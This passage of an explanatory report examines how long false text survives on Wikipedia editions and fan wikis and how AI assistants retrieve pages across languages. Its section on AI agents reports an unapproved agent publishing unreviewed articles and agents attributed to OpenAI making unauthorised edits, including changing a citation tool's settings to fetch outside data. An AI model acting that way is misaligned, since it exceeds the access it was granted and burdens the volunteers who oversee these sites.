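| October 2021 | The wiki loses its official status |
| January 2023 | Fandom stops people from editing without an account |
| July 2023 | Editors settle on a shortlist of four new hosts |
| 24 September 2023 | The wiki moves to Weird Gloop, and the old copy stays on Fandom |

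The number of reviewers may have started to fall before the move. Fandom turned off anonymous editing to comply with a US children's privacy law, which reduced vandalism but also overall activity on the wiki. Some of the people who stopped editing had presumably been fixing mistakes.

Editors were also angry about advertising, pop-ups and features that no longer worked well. According to PC Gamer's *Official Minecraft wiki editors so furious at Fandom's degraded functionality and popups*, 42 contributors voted to leave. Although that is a small number for one of the world's most popular games, a few dozen committed people can do much of the checking on a volunteer site.

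After the move, the new wiki had to compete with the old one for readers. The player newsletter Premium Minecraft's *Weekly Newsletter* (2023) predicted that the Fandom copy would keep ranking high in search results. Years of links from other websites would have helped it. Editors had been able to merge the two earlier Minecraft wikis when both were on Fandom. After 2023, the two copies belonged to rival hosts, and Fandom, which earns money from advertising, had little reason to send visitors elsewhere.

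The old copy may still be maintained. Its own article on Minecraft Wiki mentions the move and says that anyone with a Fandom account can still edit almost every page. PC Gamer's *Minecraft wiki completes exit from Fandom* predicted that a game of this size would attract new contributors there. A wiki about an obscure game would be much less likely to find replacements. A page-by-page comparison of the two wikis would be needed to show whether the old one has become worse, and by how much.

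If nobody does replace them, the pages can become false even if nobody edits them. Minecraft's developers keep changing the game, so a recipe that was correct in September 2023 may no longer work. A patroller would find no bad edit to revert. An assistant that retrieved both copies might find that they disagreed and have to guess which was current. Where they agreed, the second copy would not independently confirm the first, just as a translation of one of Zhemao's articles would not confirm the original.

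More wikis have followed. In *Why we're helping more wikis move away from Fandom*, Lee (2024) announced that Weird Gloop had taken over hosting the official League of Legends wiki, with help from the game's developer, and wanted to help other communities leave Fandom. Moving may well be good for the editors and the pages they take with them, but every move that leaves a copy online creates a second set of pages to maintain.

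In 2025 Fandom introduced a code of conduct for administrators, revised its policy on new wikis and acceptable content, and added guidelines on notability, according to Fandom's *Recent Blog Posts*. Fandom can use these rules to deal with an abusive administrator or an unsuitable wiki, but it would still need someone who plays the game to find an outdated recipe on a game wiki.

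## How long false text survives, and who is there to catch it

The false text on the Scots, Chinese and Croatian editions stayed up for years, but those cases became news partly because they lasted so long. Most hoaxes that volunteers find on English Wikipedia last less than a day.

### Hoax articles on English Wikipedia

Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have reviewed new articles on English Wikipedia. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, found that the volunteers reviewed 80% of new articles within an hour of publication and 95% within a day. They also measured the time between a volunteer's review and an editor's flag for 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted.

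| Time since review | Share of the hoaxes flagged by then |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

Nearly all detection happened during the first review or within an hour of it. A hoax that survived its first day had a 90% chance of lasting at least another day, 50% of lasting another month and 18% of lasting another year. Full lifetimes were slightly longer, because these figures exclude the wait for a review and the discussion before deletion. Editors deleted 88% of the articles within a day of flagging them.

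Most of the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. Their median was three views a day, close to the 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. But 24 hoaxes got more than 10,000 views each.

Later readers may have caught so few because a hoax is hard to recognise from its text. Kumar and colleagues showed paid raters 320 pairs of articles, each with one hoax and one genuine article of similar appearance, and told them not to search the web. The raters picked the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that also used information from outside the article, such as the author's editing history, was right 86% of the time, but 47% of the time when it could use only the article's appearance.

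### Hoaxes that nobody has found

These percentages cover only hoaxes that somebody noticed. When the researchers ran their program over the edition's history, it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. The article had been up for six years and 11 months. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it.

Nobody knows how many undetected hoaxes remain. If there were 2,000, all over a year old, the share caught within a day would fall from 92% to 84%, and the share lasting more than a year would rise from 1% to about 9.5%. So the finding that editors catch most hoaxes quickly is fairly safe, but the 1% figure could be far too low.

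The sample also leaves out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, like the details Zhemao added to Chinese articles about the Qing dynasty. Wikipedia has no tag that marks a single sentence as a hoax, so researchers can't easily collect these statements. The study would also be hard to repeat, because most of the deleted articles were available only under a non-disclosure agreement. Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes* offers 64 of them for download.

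### False details and withdrawn research

Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes a test of how long individual false statements survive on English Wikipedia. Alexander Halavais, a professor, added small errors, including a claim that the film The Rescuers Down Under had won an Oscar. He expected them to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours. The errors may not have been independent tests, since a volunteer who catches one bad edit can look up that person's other edits.

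Magnus also measured how often editors quickly corrected small inaccurate changes, in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He repeated the study 15 years later and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), although the community had changed. Both studies measured early correction, so they don't show what happens to an error that survives the first few days.

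The findings on retracted research are much less reassuring. When a journal retracts, or withdraws, a paper because of error or misconduct, a Wikipedia article that cites it may rest on invalid evidence. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Of these, 71.6% needed repair at first, either because the citation was older than the retraction or because an editor had added it afterwards without a warning. These problems lasted a median of 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years.

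This study largely avoids the bias in the hoax figures. The researchers got their list of retractions from a database outside Wikipedia, so they could count problems that no Wikipedia editor had noticed.

However, a claim may be true even if a paper cited for it was retracted. The researchers also counted a citation as repaired only if an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the main text. They did not count notices in the reference list, though a careful reader might have seen them.

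The median time to correct a Wikipedia citation to a retracted paper was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Editors tended to correct a citation sooner if a program called RetractionBot had flagged it, and later if academics had cited the paper often. Many people read the affected articles, but they can't tell from an ordinary citation that a journal has withdrawn the paper.

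All of these measurements come from English Wikipedia. None of the studies timed how long false text lasts on a small edition. The Scots and Greenlandic cases show that it can last for years, but not how long it usually lasts.

### A simple model of lifetime

A simple model can show why the number of competent readers matters so much. Suppose that people able to judge a false claim read it r times a day, and that each of these readings has a probability q of leading to its removal. It takes 1/q such readings on average to remove the claim, so:

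mean lifetime in days = 1 / (r × q)

As a made-up example, suppose one competent reading in 20 leads to removal (q = 0.05). The rate could be this low because many people who notice a mistake just close the page, and others doubt their own memory. If competent people read the false claim 20 times a day, it lasts one day on average. If they read it once every ten days (r = 0.1), it lasts 200 days on average, and about 16% of such claims last more than a year.

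Readers who can't judge the claim don't count towards r. The article on the Kashin silver mine may have had plenty of readers, but r stayed close to zero because hardly any of them knew the history of medieval Tver. On Croatian Wikipedia, r was high for the article on Jasenovac, since many Croatians could see what was wrong with it. But q was close to zero, because administrators undid corrections and blocked the people who made them.

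### Do quiet editions have fewer false claims?

Small editions can attract less vandalism, as Johnson and Lescak note, and it might seem to follow that they contain less false text. But the number of false claims standing at any one time depends on how long they last as well as how often people add them:

false claims standing = claims added per day × mean lifetime in days

The number of false claims on a wiki levels off when editors remove them as fast as other people add them. If people add one false claim a day and each lasts 200 days on average, the number levels off at about 200.

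| Illustrative edition | Claims added per day | Mean lifetime | Claims standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 100 | 1 day | 100 |
| Quiet | 1 | 200 days | 200 |

The quiet edition gets a hundredth as many false claims as the busy one, but has twice as many uncorrected at any time. It also has fewer articles, so the difference per article is even larger. If the busy edition had a million articles and the quiet one 10,000, the busy edition would have one false claim per 10,000 articles and the quiet one would have one per 50.

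Some evidence suggests that hoaxes follow public attention, which quiet editions have less of. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, studied 83 hoaxes on the English edition. They used the articles each hoax linked to as a rough guide to its subject, and compared traffic to those articles in the week before the hoax appeared with traffic in the week after. They did the same for genuine articles created on the same day as the hoax. In 75 of the 83 cases, the traffic leaned more towards the week before than it did for the average genuine article.

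The researchers measured this by taking the difference between the two weeks' median traffic and dividing it by the sum of the two medians. For example, 600 views before and 400 after would give 0.2. Hoaxes scored 0.123 higher than genuine articles on average. The published margin of error, less than 0.001 either way, is far too small for a sample of 83 hoaxes, eight of which did not score higher. The count of 75 that did is therefore better evidence than the average. All 83 came from a public list of hoaxes that had lasted over a month or attracted press coverage, so they may differ from the many that volunteers catch at once.

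If the same pattern holds elsewhere, quiet editions should attract fewer hoaxes. Elebiary and Ciampaglia expect a similar but perhaps weaker pattern in other languages, which they did not study. But quiet editions also have fewer readers to remove hoaxes. Suppose one edition has a hundredth of another's traffic, and therefore a hundredth of the new false claims and a hundredth of the readings by people able to spot them. Each claim would last 100 times as long, so the two editions would end up with the same number of uncorrected false claims at any given time.

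The quiet edition could still have fewer false claims than the busy one. In the first example, it would if people added one to it less than once every two days. An edition like Inari Saami, where a fluent speaker copy-edits every article, also has a much higher r than its traffic suggests.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives every claim on an edition the same r and q, but some claims are much harder to catch than others. Suppose that 90 of every 100 false claims last a day and the other ten last 1,000 days. The average lifetime is then about 101 days. If people add one false claim a day, the edition contains about 101 at any time, and 100 of those are the long-lived kind. A false claim that a reader comes across is therefore likely to have escaped many checks already.

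The English hoaxes fit this version better. Kumar and colleagues found that the longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to survive another month. With a single r and q, that chance would be the same at every age. It rises partly because the hoaxes that are easiest to spot are removed first, and partly because most of the checking happens when an article is new and volunteers are reviewing it.

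They also found that hoaxes with more daily views disappeared only slightly sooner. The correlation between daily views and survival time was −0.23, where −1 would mean that the most viewed hoaxes always went first. The weak correlation suggests that page views are a poor substitute for r, or that q varies widely between hoaxes.

The model also does not account for discoveries that remove many claims at once. Yifan's post about Zhemao led volunteers to delete most of her articles within days, so the lifetimes of those articles were not independent. Pages can also become false without an edit, as when a recipe on the old Minecraft wiki became outdated. The model counts every claim equally, so a claim about an imaginary god has the same weight as one about the dose of a medicine.

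### An unread page on the largest edition

English Wikipedia also has pages that hardly anyone reads. On 29 May 2005 an unregistered user created an article about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Australian Aboriginal god of "earthly knowledge and physical might". The name was probably "Jared Owens" with different spacing and punctuation. The two-sentence article had no sources. The same person also added "Yohrmum" to a list of Australian deities, but other editors removed that entry much sooner.

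The article on Jar'Edo Wens lasted almost ten years, until March 2015. It appeared before volunteers began reviewing all new articles, so it never went through the check that catches most hoaxes. In August 2009 an editor tagged it for several problems, including a lack of sources, but left it up. Nobody flagged it as a possible hoax until November 2014.

By then the god had appeared in a 2012 book on atheism, in a list of gods that people no longer worship. Editors had also translated the article into French, Polish, Russian and Turkish. Deleting the English version did not remove the translations. Some, including the Polish one, were still online when the story broke, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

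Other hoaxes have since broken its record. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* describes one that lasted ten years and one month on a page that no other article linked to. In August 2020 editors deleted an article about Mustelodon, an invented prehistoric mammal, after 14 years and nine months. The Signpost reported that this was the longest documented lifetime at the time.

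False text can also survive where readership is high. An English Wikipedia article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, held "good article" status for about five years. Editors had read it closely enough to approve its quality, as they had with Zhemao's.

English Wikipedia has far more people who might eventually open a neglected page and recognise the problem. But it also has over seven million articles, so even if only a very small proportion go unread, that is thousands of pages.

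### Patrollers from outside

Besides the global administrators, small editions get help from the Small Wiki Monitoring Team, a loose group of volunteers who watch recent changes and revert vandalism and spam.

Outside patrollers raise the number of people who look at each edit, but q, the chance that each of them catches a problem, depends heavily on what the problem is. Suppose an edition contains 100 obscenities and 100 wrong dates, and a patroller who doesn't know the language catches 95 of the obscenities and one of the wrong dates. The edition now looks cleaner, so readers have less reason to suspect the 99 wrong dates that remain.

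A patroller can use translation software to read a suspicious edit, but needs a source to check whether it is true. For a small town's founding date, the only source may be a local book in the same language as the edit. Reverting on a hunch is also risky, because if the editor was right, the revert may drive away one of the few people who could have caught the next error.

English Wikipedia has much more automated help. Its tools include an extensive set of filters, a bot called ClueBot NG that reverts vandalism, and software that highlights suspicious edits for patrollers, according to Johnson and Lescak.

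### Software that scores edits

*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that can extend some of this help to more languages. It estimates how likely editors are to revert an edit, so patrollers can check the most suspicious edits first.

The program separates each edit into added, removed and changed text. Adapted versions of Multilingual BERT, the language model trained on the teenager's Scots articles, score each kind of change and the page title. A second program combines those scores with details such as the size of the edit, the language and whether the editor was logged in. The researchers trained the system on about 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on edits from the following week.

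They compared it with ORES, the system then in use, on the languages that both covered.

| Measure | New system | ORES |
|---|---|---|
| Languages covered | 47 | 28 |
| Chance of ranking a reverted edit above one that editors kept | 88% | 84% |
| Flagged edits that editors had reverted, with the threshold set to catch 75% of reverts | 28% | 22% |

A patroller would have to check about 268 flagged edits with the new system, or about 341 with ORES, to catch 75 of 100 edits that deserve a revert. The lighter workload is useful for a small team.

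The new system did about as well on the languages that ORES didn't cover, scoring 87% on the ranking test. It matched or beat ORES in every language that ORES covered and that had enough test edits to compare. Both systems tended to do worse on editions where people without accounts made a larger share of the edits.

The 47 languages are among the most edited and make up only about a seventh of Wikipedia's languages. Trokhymovych and colleagues used one model for all 47, partly so that others would be easier to add, but they did not test the model on the smallest editions.

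The system would also have missed much of the false text in the earlier cases. It doesn't score new pages, so it would have skipped Zhemao's 206 articles and the thousands a teenager wrote for Scots Wikipedia. Its strongest clue is whether the editor was logged in, and Zhemao had an established account. Adding the language models' scores raised the ranking result only from about 87% to 88%. A language model is unlikely to detect a changed date, since "1344" and "1434" look equally normal in a sentence.

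A deeper problem is that the program learns from reverts. If no editor on an edition recognises a false date, it stays in place and enters the training data as a good edit. On Croatian Wikipedia before 2020, administrators reverted accurate additions, so a program trained on their decisions would have learned to flag such additions.

Even revert rates are hard to interpret. In the training data, editors reverted about 1% of edits on the Esperanto edition and 27% on the Hindi one. Esperanto Wikipedia may receive better edits, or its editors may let more bad ones through.

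### Text and edits from AI agents

AI can increase the number of edits that need checking without adding people to check them. In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began publishing articles on English Wikipedia, including one on methods for supervising AI systems. The account belonged to an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human direction) run by Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent chose the subjects, and nobody reviewed its edits before publication.

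The account's user page said that it used AI. Editors accepted some of its changes, then flagged an article as probable AI text on about 6 March. An administrator blocked the account because it wasn't approved to run as a bot. IBTimes UK doesn't report that the articles contained false statements. Later that month, the edition's editors voted 40 to 2 to ban the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and basic copy-editing under human supervision.

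TomWikiAssist was fairly easy to catch because it disclosed that it was an agent and worked on the edition with the most patrollers. On an edition with three administrators, an undisclosed agent could publish far more than the administrators could read.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026). It said that almost all were tests in sandboxes, where people practise editing, and that none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation found no sign that agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate with one another.

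These edits are therefore not an example of AI putting false text into articles, but people still had to find and identify them. The Foundation also attributes millions of automated requests to OpenAI's agents, and thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata search service in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but had not verified any link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

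AI-written text could increase the number of false claims in a quiet edition by adding them faster and by leaving editors less time to check each page. In the illustrative example above, the quiet edition gained one false claim a day and had 200 standing. If AI tools raised this to five a day and the number of competent readings stayed the same, the total would eventually reach 1,000. If the extra text also halved how often editors checked each page, claims would last 400 days on average and the total would reach 2,000.

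## When an assistant retrieves a page from a small edition

False text on a thinly staffed edition reaches someone through an AI assistant only if the assistant searches, finds the page, picks out the false passage and repeats it without correcting it.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks in Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, when a small town there was founded. The assistant either searches the web or answers from what its model retained in training. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) explain in an appendix to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that they let the chatbots they tested choose, as most users would.

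If the assistant searches, it writes one or more queries, which may be in Malagasy, French, English or a mixture. A retriever then ranks the documents it finds. Many retrievers do this by turning the query and each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how closely each document's embedding matches the query's. A good multilingual retriever gives a Malagasy sentence and its English translation similar embeddings, so a query can match a page in another language.

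The system usually gives the writing model the best-matching passages instead of whole pages, so a fan wiki's notice that its content is fiction can get lost. The model can also write a wrong answer from correct passages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims from Overviews against the pages cited for them. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. If a wrong answer cites a small edition, then, the edition doesn't necessarily contain the error.

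### Two chances multiplied

If a page is false on the day of the question, which depends on the lifetime of its errors, the remaining risk is a product:

risk per question = chance of retrieving the false text × chance of then using it uncorrected

The made-up numbers below compare a question in English, on a subject that has many good sources, with a question in a small language that has one page on the subject.

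| | English, many good sources | Small language, one page |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retrieving the false text | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then using it uncorrected | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Risk per question | 0.01 | 0.48 |

In English, the false page competes with many better ones and seldom reaches the model. When it does, the model usually also receives passages that contradict it. In the small language, no other page competes with the false one or contradicts it, so a person asking in that language is 48 times as likely to get the false claim as a person asking in English.

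Most of the wrong answers could still be in English. If people asked 100,000 questions in English and 100 in the small language, about 1,000 English answers and 48 small-language answers would repeat the falsehood. But those 48 would be nearly half of all the answers in the small language.

Searching in a second language can lower the risk. Suppose the assistant also searches in English and finds a reliable page, and this halves the chance that it uses the false text uncorrected, from 0.8 to 0.4. The risk then falls from 0.48 to 0.24. If nobody has written about the subject in English, the risk stays at 0.48.

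### Which language the assistant searches in

The language of a search can change its results. Harvard Gazette's *The answer to your search may depend on where you live* (2024) describes research in which people who searched for "Buddhism" in Chinese, French and English could get different and even conflicting results. When an assistant does the searching, it can use a language the user didn't choose.

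ChatGPT often searches in English even when the prompt is in another language. Peec AI, a company that analyses AI search, studied more than 10 million prompts and the 20 million background searches that ChatGPT ran for them. It kept only cases where the user's location matched the prompt's language, such as Polish prompts from Poland. In February 2026 it reported that 43% of the background searches for non-English prompts were in English. Nearly 78% of non-English prompt runs included at least one English search, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*. That share ranged from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish.

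Peec AI also states in its summary that every non-English session included an English search, which can't be true if only 78% did. The company sells its analysis to businesses that want to appear in AI answers, so its prompts may include more product questions than ordinary users ask. The languages it names also have far more text online than Greenlandic or Malagasy.

Search Engine Land compared citations to dozens of multilingual websites and found that ChatGPT strongly favoured their English pages, while Google's AI answers and Microsoft's Copilot did not.

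For *Sources of Truth* (2026), researchers asked several assistants three questions about mental health in seven languages and counted the sources in each answer. The languages included Twi, a smaller language spoken in Ghana.

| Assistant | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi; none in 33% of Twi answers and 23% of Japanese ones |
| Google AI Overviews | None in 30% of Hindi answers |
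| Perplexity | Averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in all seven languages |

An answer with no sources probably comes from the model's memory, so a false page could affect it only through training. When assistants cited sources in Twi answers, 37.6% of the citations led to pages in Twi or on a Ghanaian domain. Local pages can therefore reach a user even in a language with little online text. The study doesn't show how many of those pages were on Wikipedia.

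Some research systems choose a language explicitly. In *MARS* (2026), an agent searches separate Wikipedia collections, one per language. Its instructions call the language of the question "a useful starting point" and suggest looking elsewhere if another edition may cover the subject better. The agent also translates names before it searches. Such an agent could go straight to a small edition for a question about the region where people speak its language, even if the user asked in English.

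Researchers have done little testing of such agents across languages. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) says most research on them is limited to one language or one subject, so it translates the evidence in an existing test into other languages. *CocoonBench* (2026) gives agents tasks that require evidence in more than one language, and checks whether a search in a single language would still reveal the answer.

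Outsiders often can't see the searches that commercial assistants run. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) examines how a user's language and location separately affect an AI search tool's recommendations. The tool returned no citations, so the researchers could not rule out that the language of the question affected the recommendations by changing what the tool retrieved. Ordinary search results are not a reliable substitute. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of Google's results for the same query.

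### Which languages the retriever favours

The retriever and the writing model may favour different languages, so researchers test them separately. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, tested retrievers by translating documents. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for writing an answer from retrieved documents.)

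Park and Lee retrieved documents from several Wikipedia editions, translated them into one language and ranked them again. If the documents rose in the ranking, the retriever favoured that language. The score is the number of places gained as a percentage of the maximum possible. For example, if one document rises from fifth to second and another stays ninth, they gain 3 of a possible 12 places, for a score of 25.

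For most languages, translating the documents into English raised the scores more than translating them into the language of the question. However, Park, Kim and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) that this is mostly because more of the answers are in English. In their test set, English Wikipedia held 73% of the passages that answered the questions, and none of the six other editions they list held more than 1.4%. They used a regression to estimate how much of each score came from factors such as an edition's size and the location of the answers, and subtracted that part.

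| Language of the question | Original score: same language | Original score: English | Adjusted score: same language | Adjusted score: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers fundamentally favour documents in the language of the question. The adjusted scores support this for questions in Portuguese, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, but still show a slight preference for English documents when the question is in French, Italian or Spanish. The original scores may be a better guide to what a user gets, because much of the evidence on the web is in English and an assistant can't subtract that advantage.

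The tests covered eight languages, all with large Wikipedias. Retrievers may work much worse in small languages. BGE-M3, one of the tested models, was trained on text in 194 languages, but English and Chinese made up 64% of it. With so little training text in each of the other languages, it might match a question poorly even to a page in the same language.

### Which documents the writing model uses

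In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave documents directly to six openly available models, without a retriever. They started with English questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and English documents that answered them. Another model wrote a short report on each question and cited a document after each statement. The researchers then used automated checks to keep only statements that their citations clearly supported, which left 792.

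They then gave each model a statement without its citation and checked whether the model predicted the right document. Next they replaced that document with a machine translation and kept the others in English. Nothing else changed, so any drop in correct citations had to come from the change of language. The table gives the percentage of correct citations for three of the six models.

| Model | English | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili |
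|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) | 60.0 | 49.1 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 83.0 | 77.4 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 86.2 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

Across all six models, accuracy fell by an average of 8 percentage points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. Some of this may be due to weaker comprehension rather than a preference. Ki and colleagues found no meaningful link between the drop and translation quality, but that doesn't rule out that the models read Swahili less well. Either way, a Swahili page has less influence on an English answer when the model also has English pages.

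They also paired one relevant document with one irrelevant document for 231 English questions. Compared with when both documents were in English, the models cited the relevant one less often when only the irrelevant one was in English, and more often when only the relevant one was. A preference for English can therefore lead a model to cite a page that doesn't answer the question.

Ki and colleagues got a different result when they translated the questions into other languages. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language they tested, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the language of the question and all the others were in English. An assistant answering a question in a small language could easily retrieve a similar mix, with one local page among several English ones. The local page might then influence the answer more than its quality deserves, although the experiment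 doesn't show this directly, because the right document was always a relevant one.

Developers have good reasons to favour pages in the user's language. *MLAIRE* (2026) compares answers based on the same passage in English and in the language of the question. When the passage was in the question's language, the answers were more accurate and the model was much more likely to reply in that language. The paper also cites earlier findings that people prefer search results in their own language.

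### Where English sources protect the user

The Greenlandic edition gave Canada's population as 41. An assistant that favoured English sources would have protected a Greenlandic speaker from this error, because plenty of English pages give the correct figure.

Park and colleagues measured how much searching in English helped on about 2,700 questions. They searched both English Wikipedia and the edition in the user's language, first with the question as asked and then with an English translation. The answer score below measures how many of the reference answer's three-character sequences appeared in the answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of three models they tested.

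| Language | Answer passage in the top 50, original question | Answer passage in the top 50, English translation | Answer score, original question | Answer score, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13% | 24% | 41 | 48 |
| Chinese | 16% | 27% | 31 | 54 |
| German | 22% | 26% | 54 | 55 |
| Thai | 22% | 28% | 32 | 55 |

Chinese and Thai gained more than 20 points and German fewer than two. With another model, Qwen3, German answers got slightly worse after translation.

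These gains apply mainly to subjects that English Wikipedia covers. The test questions were originally in English, and professional translators produced the other versions, so few of them ask about subjects like a village that only its own region has written about. An English search for the founding date of a small Greenlandic settlement might find nothing, or an English page translated from the Greenlandic one.

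A strong preference for English is also a problem when the local page is right. Park and Lee warn that a retriever can return irrelevant English documents and leave out a relevant one in a less common language. The assistant would then miss an editor's carefully documented history of a town in Malagasy, even if it were the best source available.

### When sources in different languages disagree

In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) tested how language models handle documents that contradict each other. They invented a festival on a fictional planet and a war between fictional regions, so the models could not answer from memory. They then produced 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Some of the documents disagreed on facts or took opposite sides.

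In a test of eight retrievers, an average of 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question. An even mix of the five languages would have given 20%. In a separate test, writing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere received two conflicting sets of documents in different languages.

| What the answer drew on | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Documents in the language of the question | 42% |
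| Documents in another language | 30% |
| Both | 9% |
| Neither | 20% |

Fewer than one in ten answers that drew on both sets told the user about the disagreement. When neither set was in the language of the question, the models tended to favour the language with more text online.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, and language preferences can change between versions. For German, Chinese and Hindi questions with no document in the same language, an older OpenAI retriever favoured Arabic documents, while its successors favoured English ones.

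If an assistant had retrieved both the Croatian edition's pre-2020 article on Jasenovac and an English one, these results suggest it would have been more likely to follow the Croatian text when asked in Croatian. If it had done so, a Croatian speaker would have got the distorted account even though the assistant had also retrieved a better one.

Retrieving pages in more languages can make an assistant's answers more consistent. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, built BordIRLines, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories with Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. They asked a model each question in the languages of the countries that claim the territory and measured how often pairs of answers agreed.

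Command-R, a model its developer had trained for retrieval, gave answers that agreed 64.2% of the time without documents, 74.3% with documents in the language of the question, and 78.7% with documents in all the relevant languages. Under the same three conditions, a measure of how much the answers favoured the country whose language the question was in fell from 28.7 to 12.2 to 5.9. For GPT-4o, however, documents in only the language of the question lowered agreement from 79.9% to 77.2%.

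An assistant that repeated the same false claim in every language would be consistent, so agreement across languages doesn't establish accuracy. Li and colleagues measured accuracy separately, and only in English, where retrieval generally improved it. They also found that models could interpret the same documents selectively to fit an existing view, so retrieving both sides doesn't guarantee that a model will weigh them fairly.

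### Translated copies and pages the reader can't read

Translations, like those of Zhemao's article on the deportations, support a claim far less than independently written pages do. Suppose four pages in different languages give the same date for a battle, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If they were written independently, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If three are translations of the fourth, the chance is still one in ten. An assistant that counts pages would be equally confident of the date in both cases.

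Copying can also hide who wrote something. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that ChatGPT cited an English article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, through an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. The article appeared alongside verified sources, which made it look authoritative, in answers to Italian, Spanish and German prompts asking for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. Lawfare describes a similar effect when AI systems summarise and reinforce stories that many fringe websites repeat.

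In this case many users could probably have read the English article, but few people who get an answer based on a Bashkir or Greenlandic page can read that page. They could use a translation program to learn roughly what it says, but the program might correct the bad grammar that would have warned a fluent reader. Like patrollers from outside, they would still need a source to check the claim against.

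### Grok and the Seediq dialects

At a workshop in Taiwan in 2026, organisers demonstrated xAI's assistant, Grok, to speakers of Seediq, an Indigenous language. They asked it to refer to Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese into Seediq. Diff reports that the speakers found the translation understandable, with some odd grammar and word choices, but on a closer look noticed that it mixed features of different dialects.

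Seediq has four dialect communities but only one language label. According to Diff, it is unclear whether the prompt given to Grok was too vague or the retrieval system could not tell the dialects apart. Grok also may not have used the Wikipedia pages, or may have already mixed the dialects in training. Comparing its output with and without access to the site would help separate these explanations.

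The demonstration doesn't show that Seediq Wikipedia contained anything false. Articles in different dialects can each be correct, with errors appearing only when a model mixes the dialects, much as fan fiction becomes false when its label is removed. Someone who doesn't speak Seediq would have seen a fluent paragraph and missed the mixing.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of several hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, often in machine translation. DFRLab, a disinformation research group at the Atlantic Council, and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to these sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions.

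| Wikipedia edition | Links to the network |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |

The Russian and Ukrainian editions had 79% of the links. The Bashkir and Tatar editions, written in minority languages of Russia, had about as many links as the much larger French and Chinese editions. DFRLab takes this as a sign that someone is targeting audiences within Russia. But local editors may have used the sites as convenient sources for regional news, and the counts don't show who added the links or why.

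As with the retracted papers, a sentence can be true even if its source is bad, and many of the Russian articles were biographies or accounts of local politics. The links show that editors on 44 editions had accepted or overlooked a bad source, but someone would have to check the sentences to calculate an error rate.

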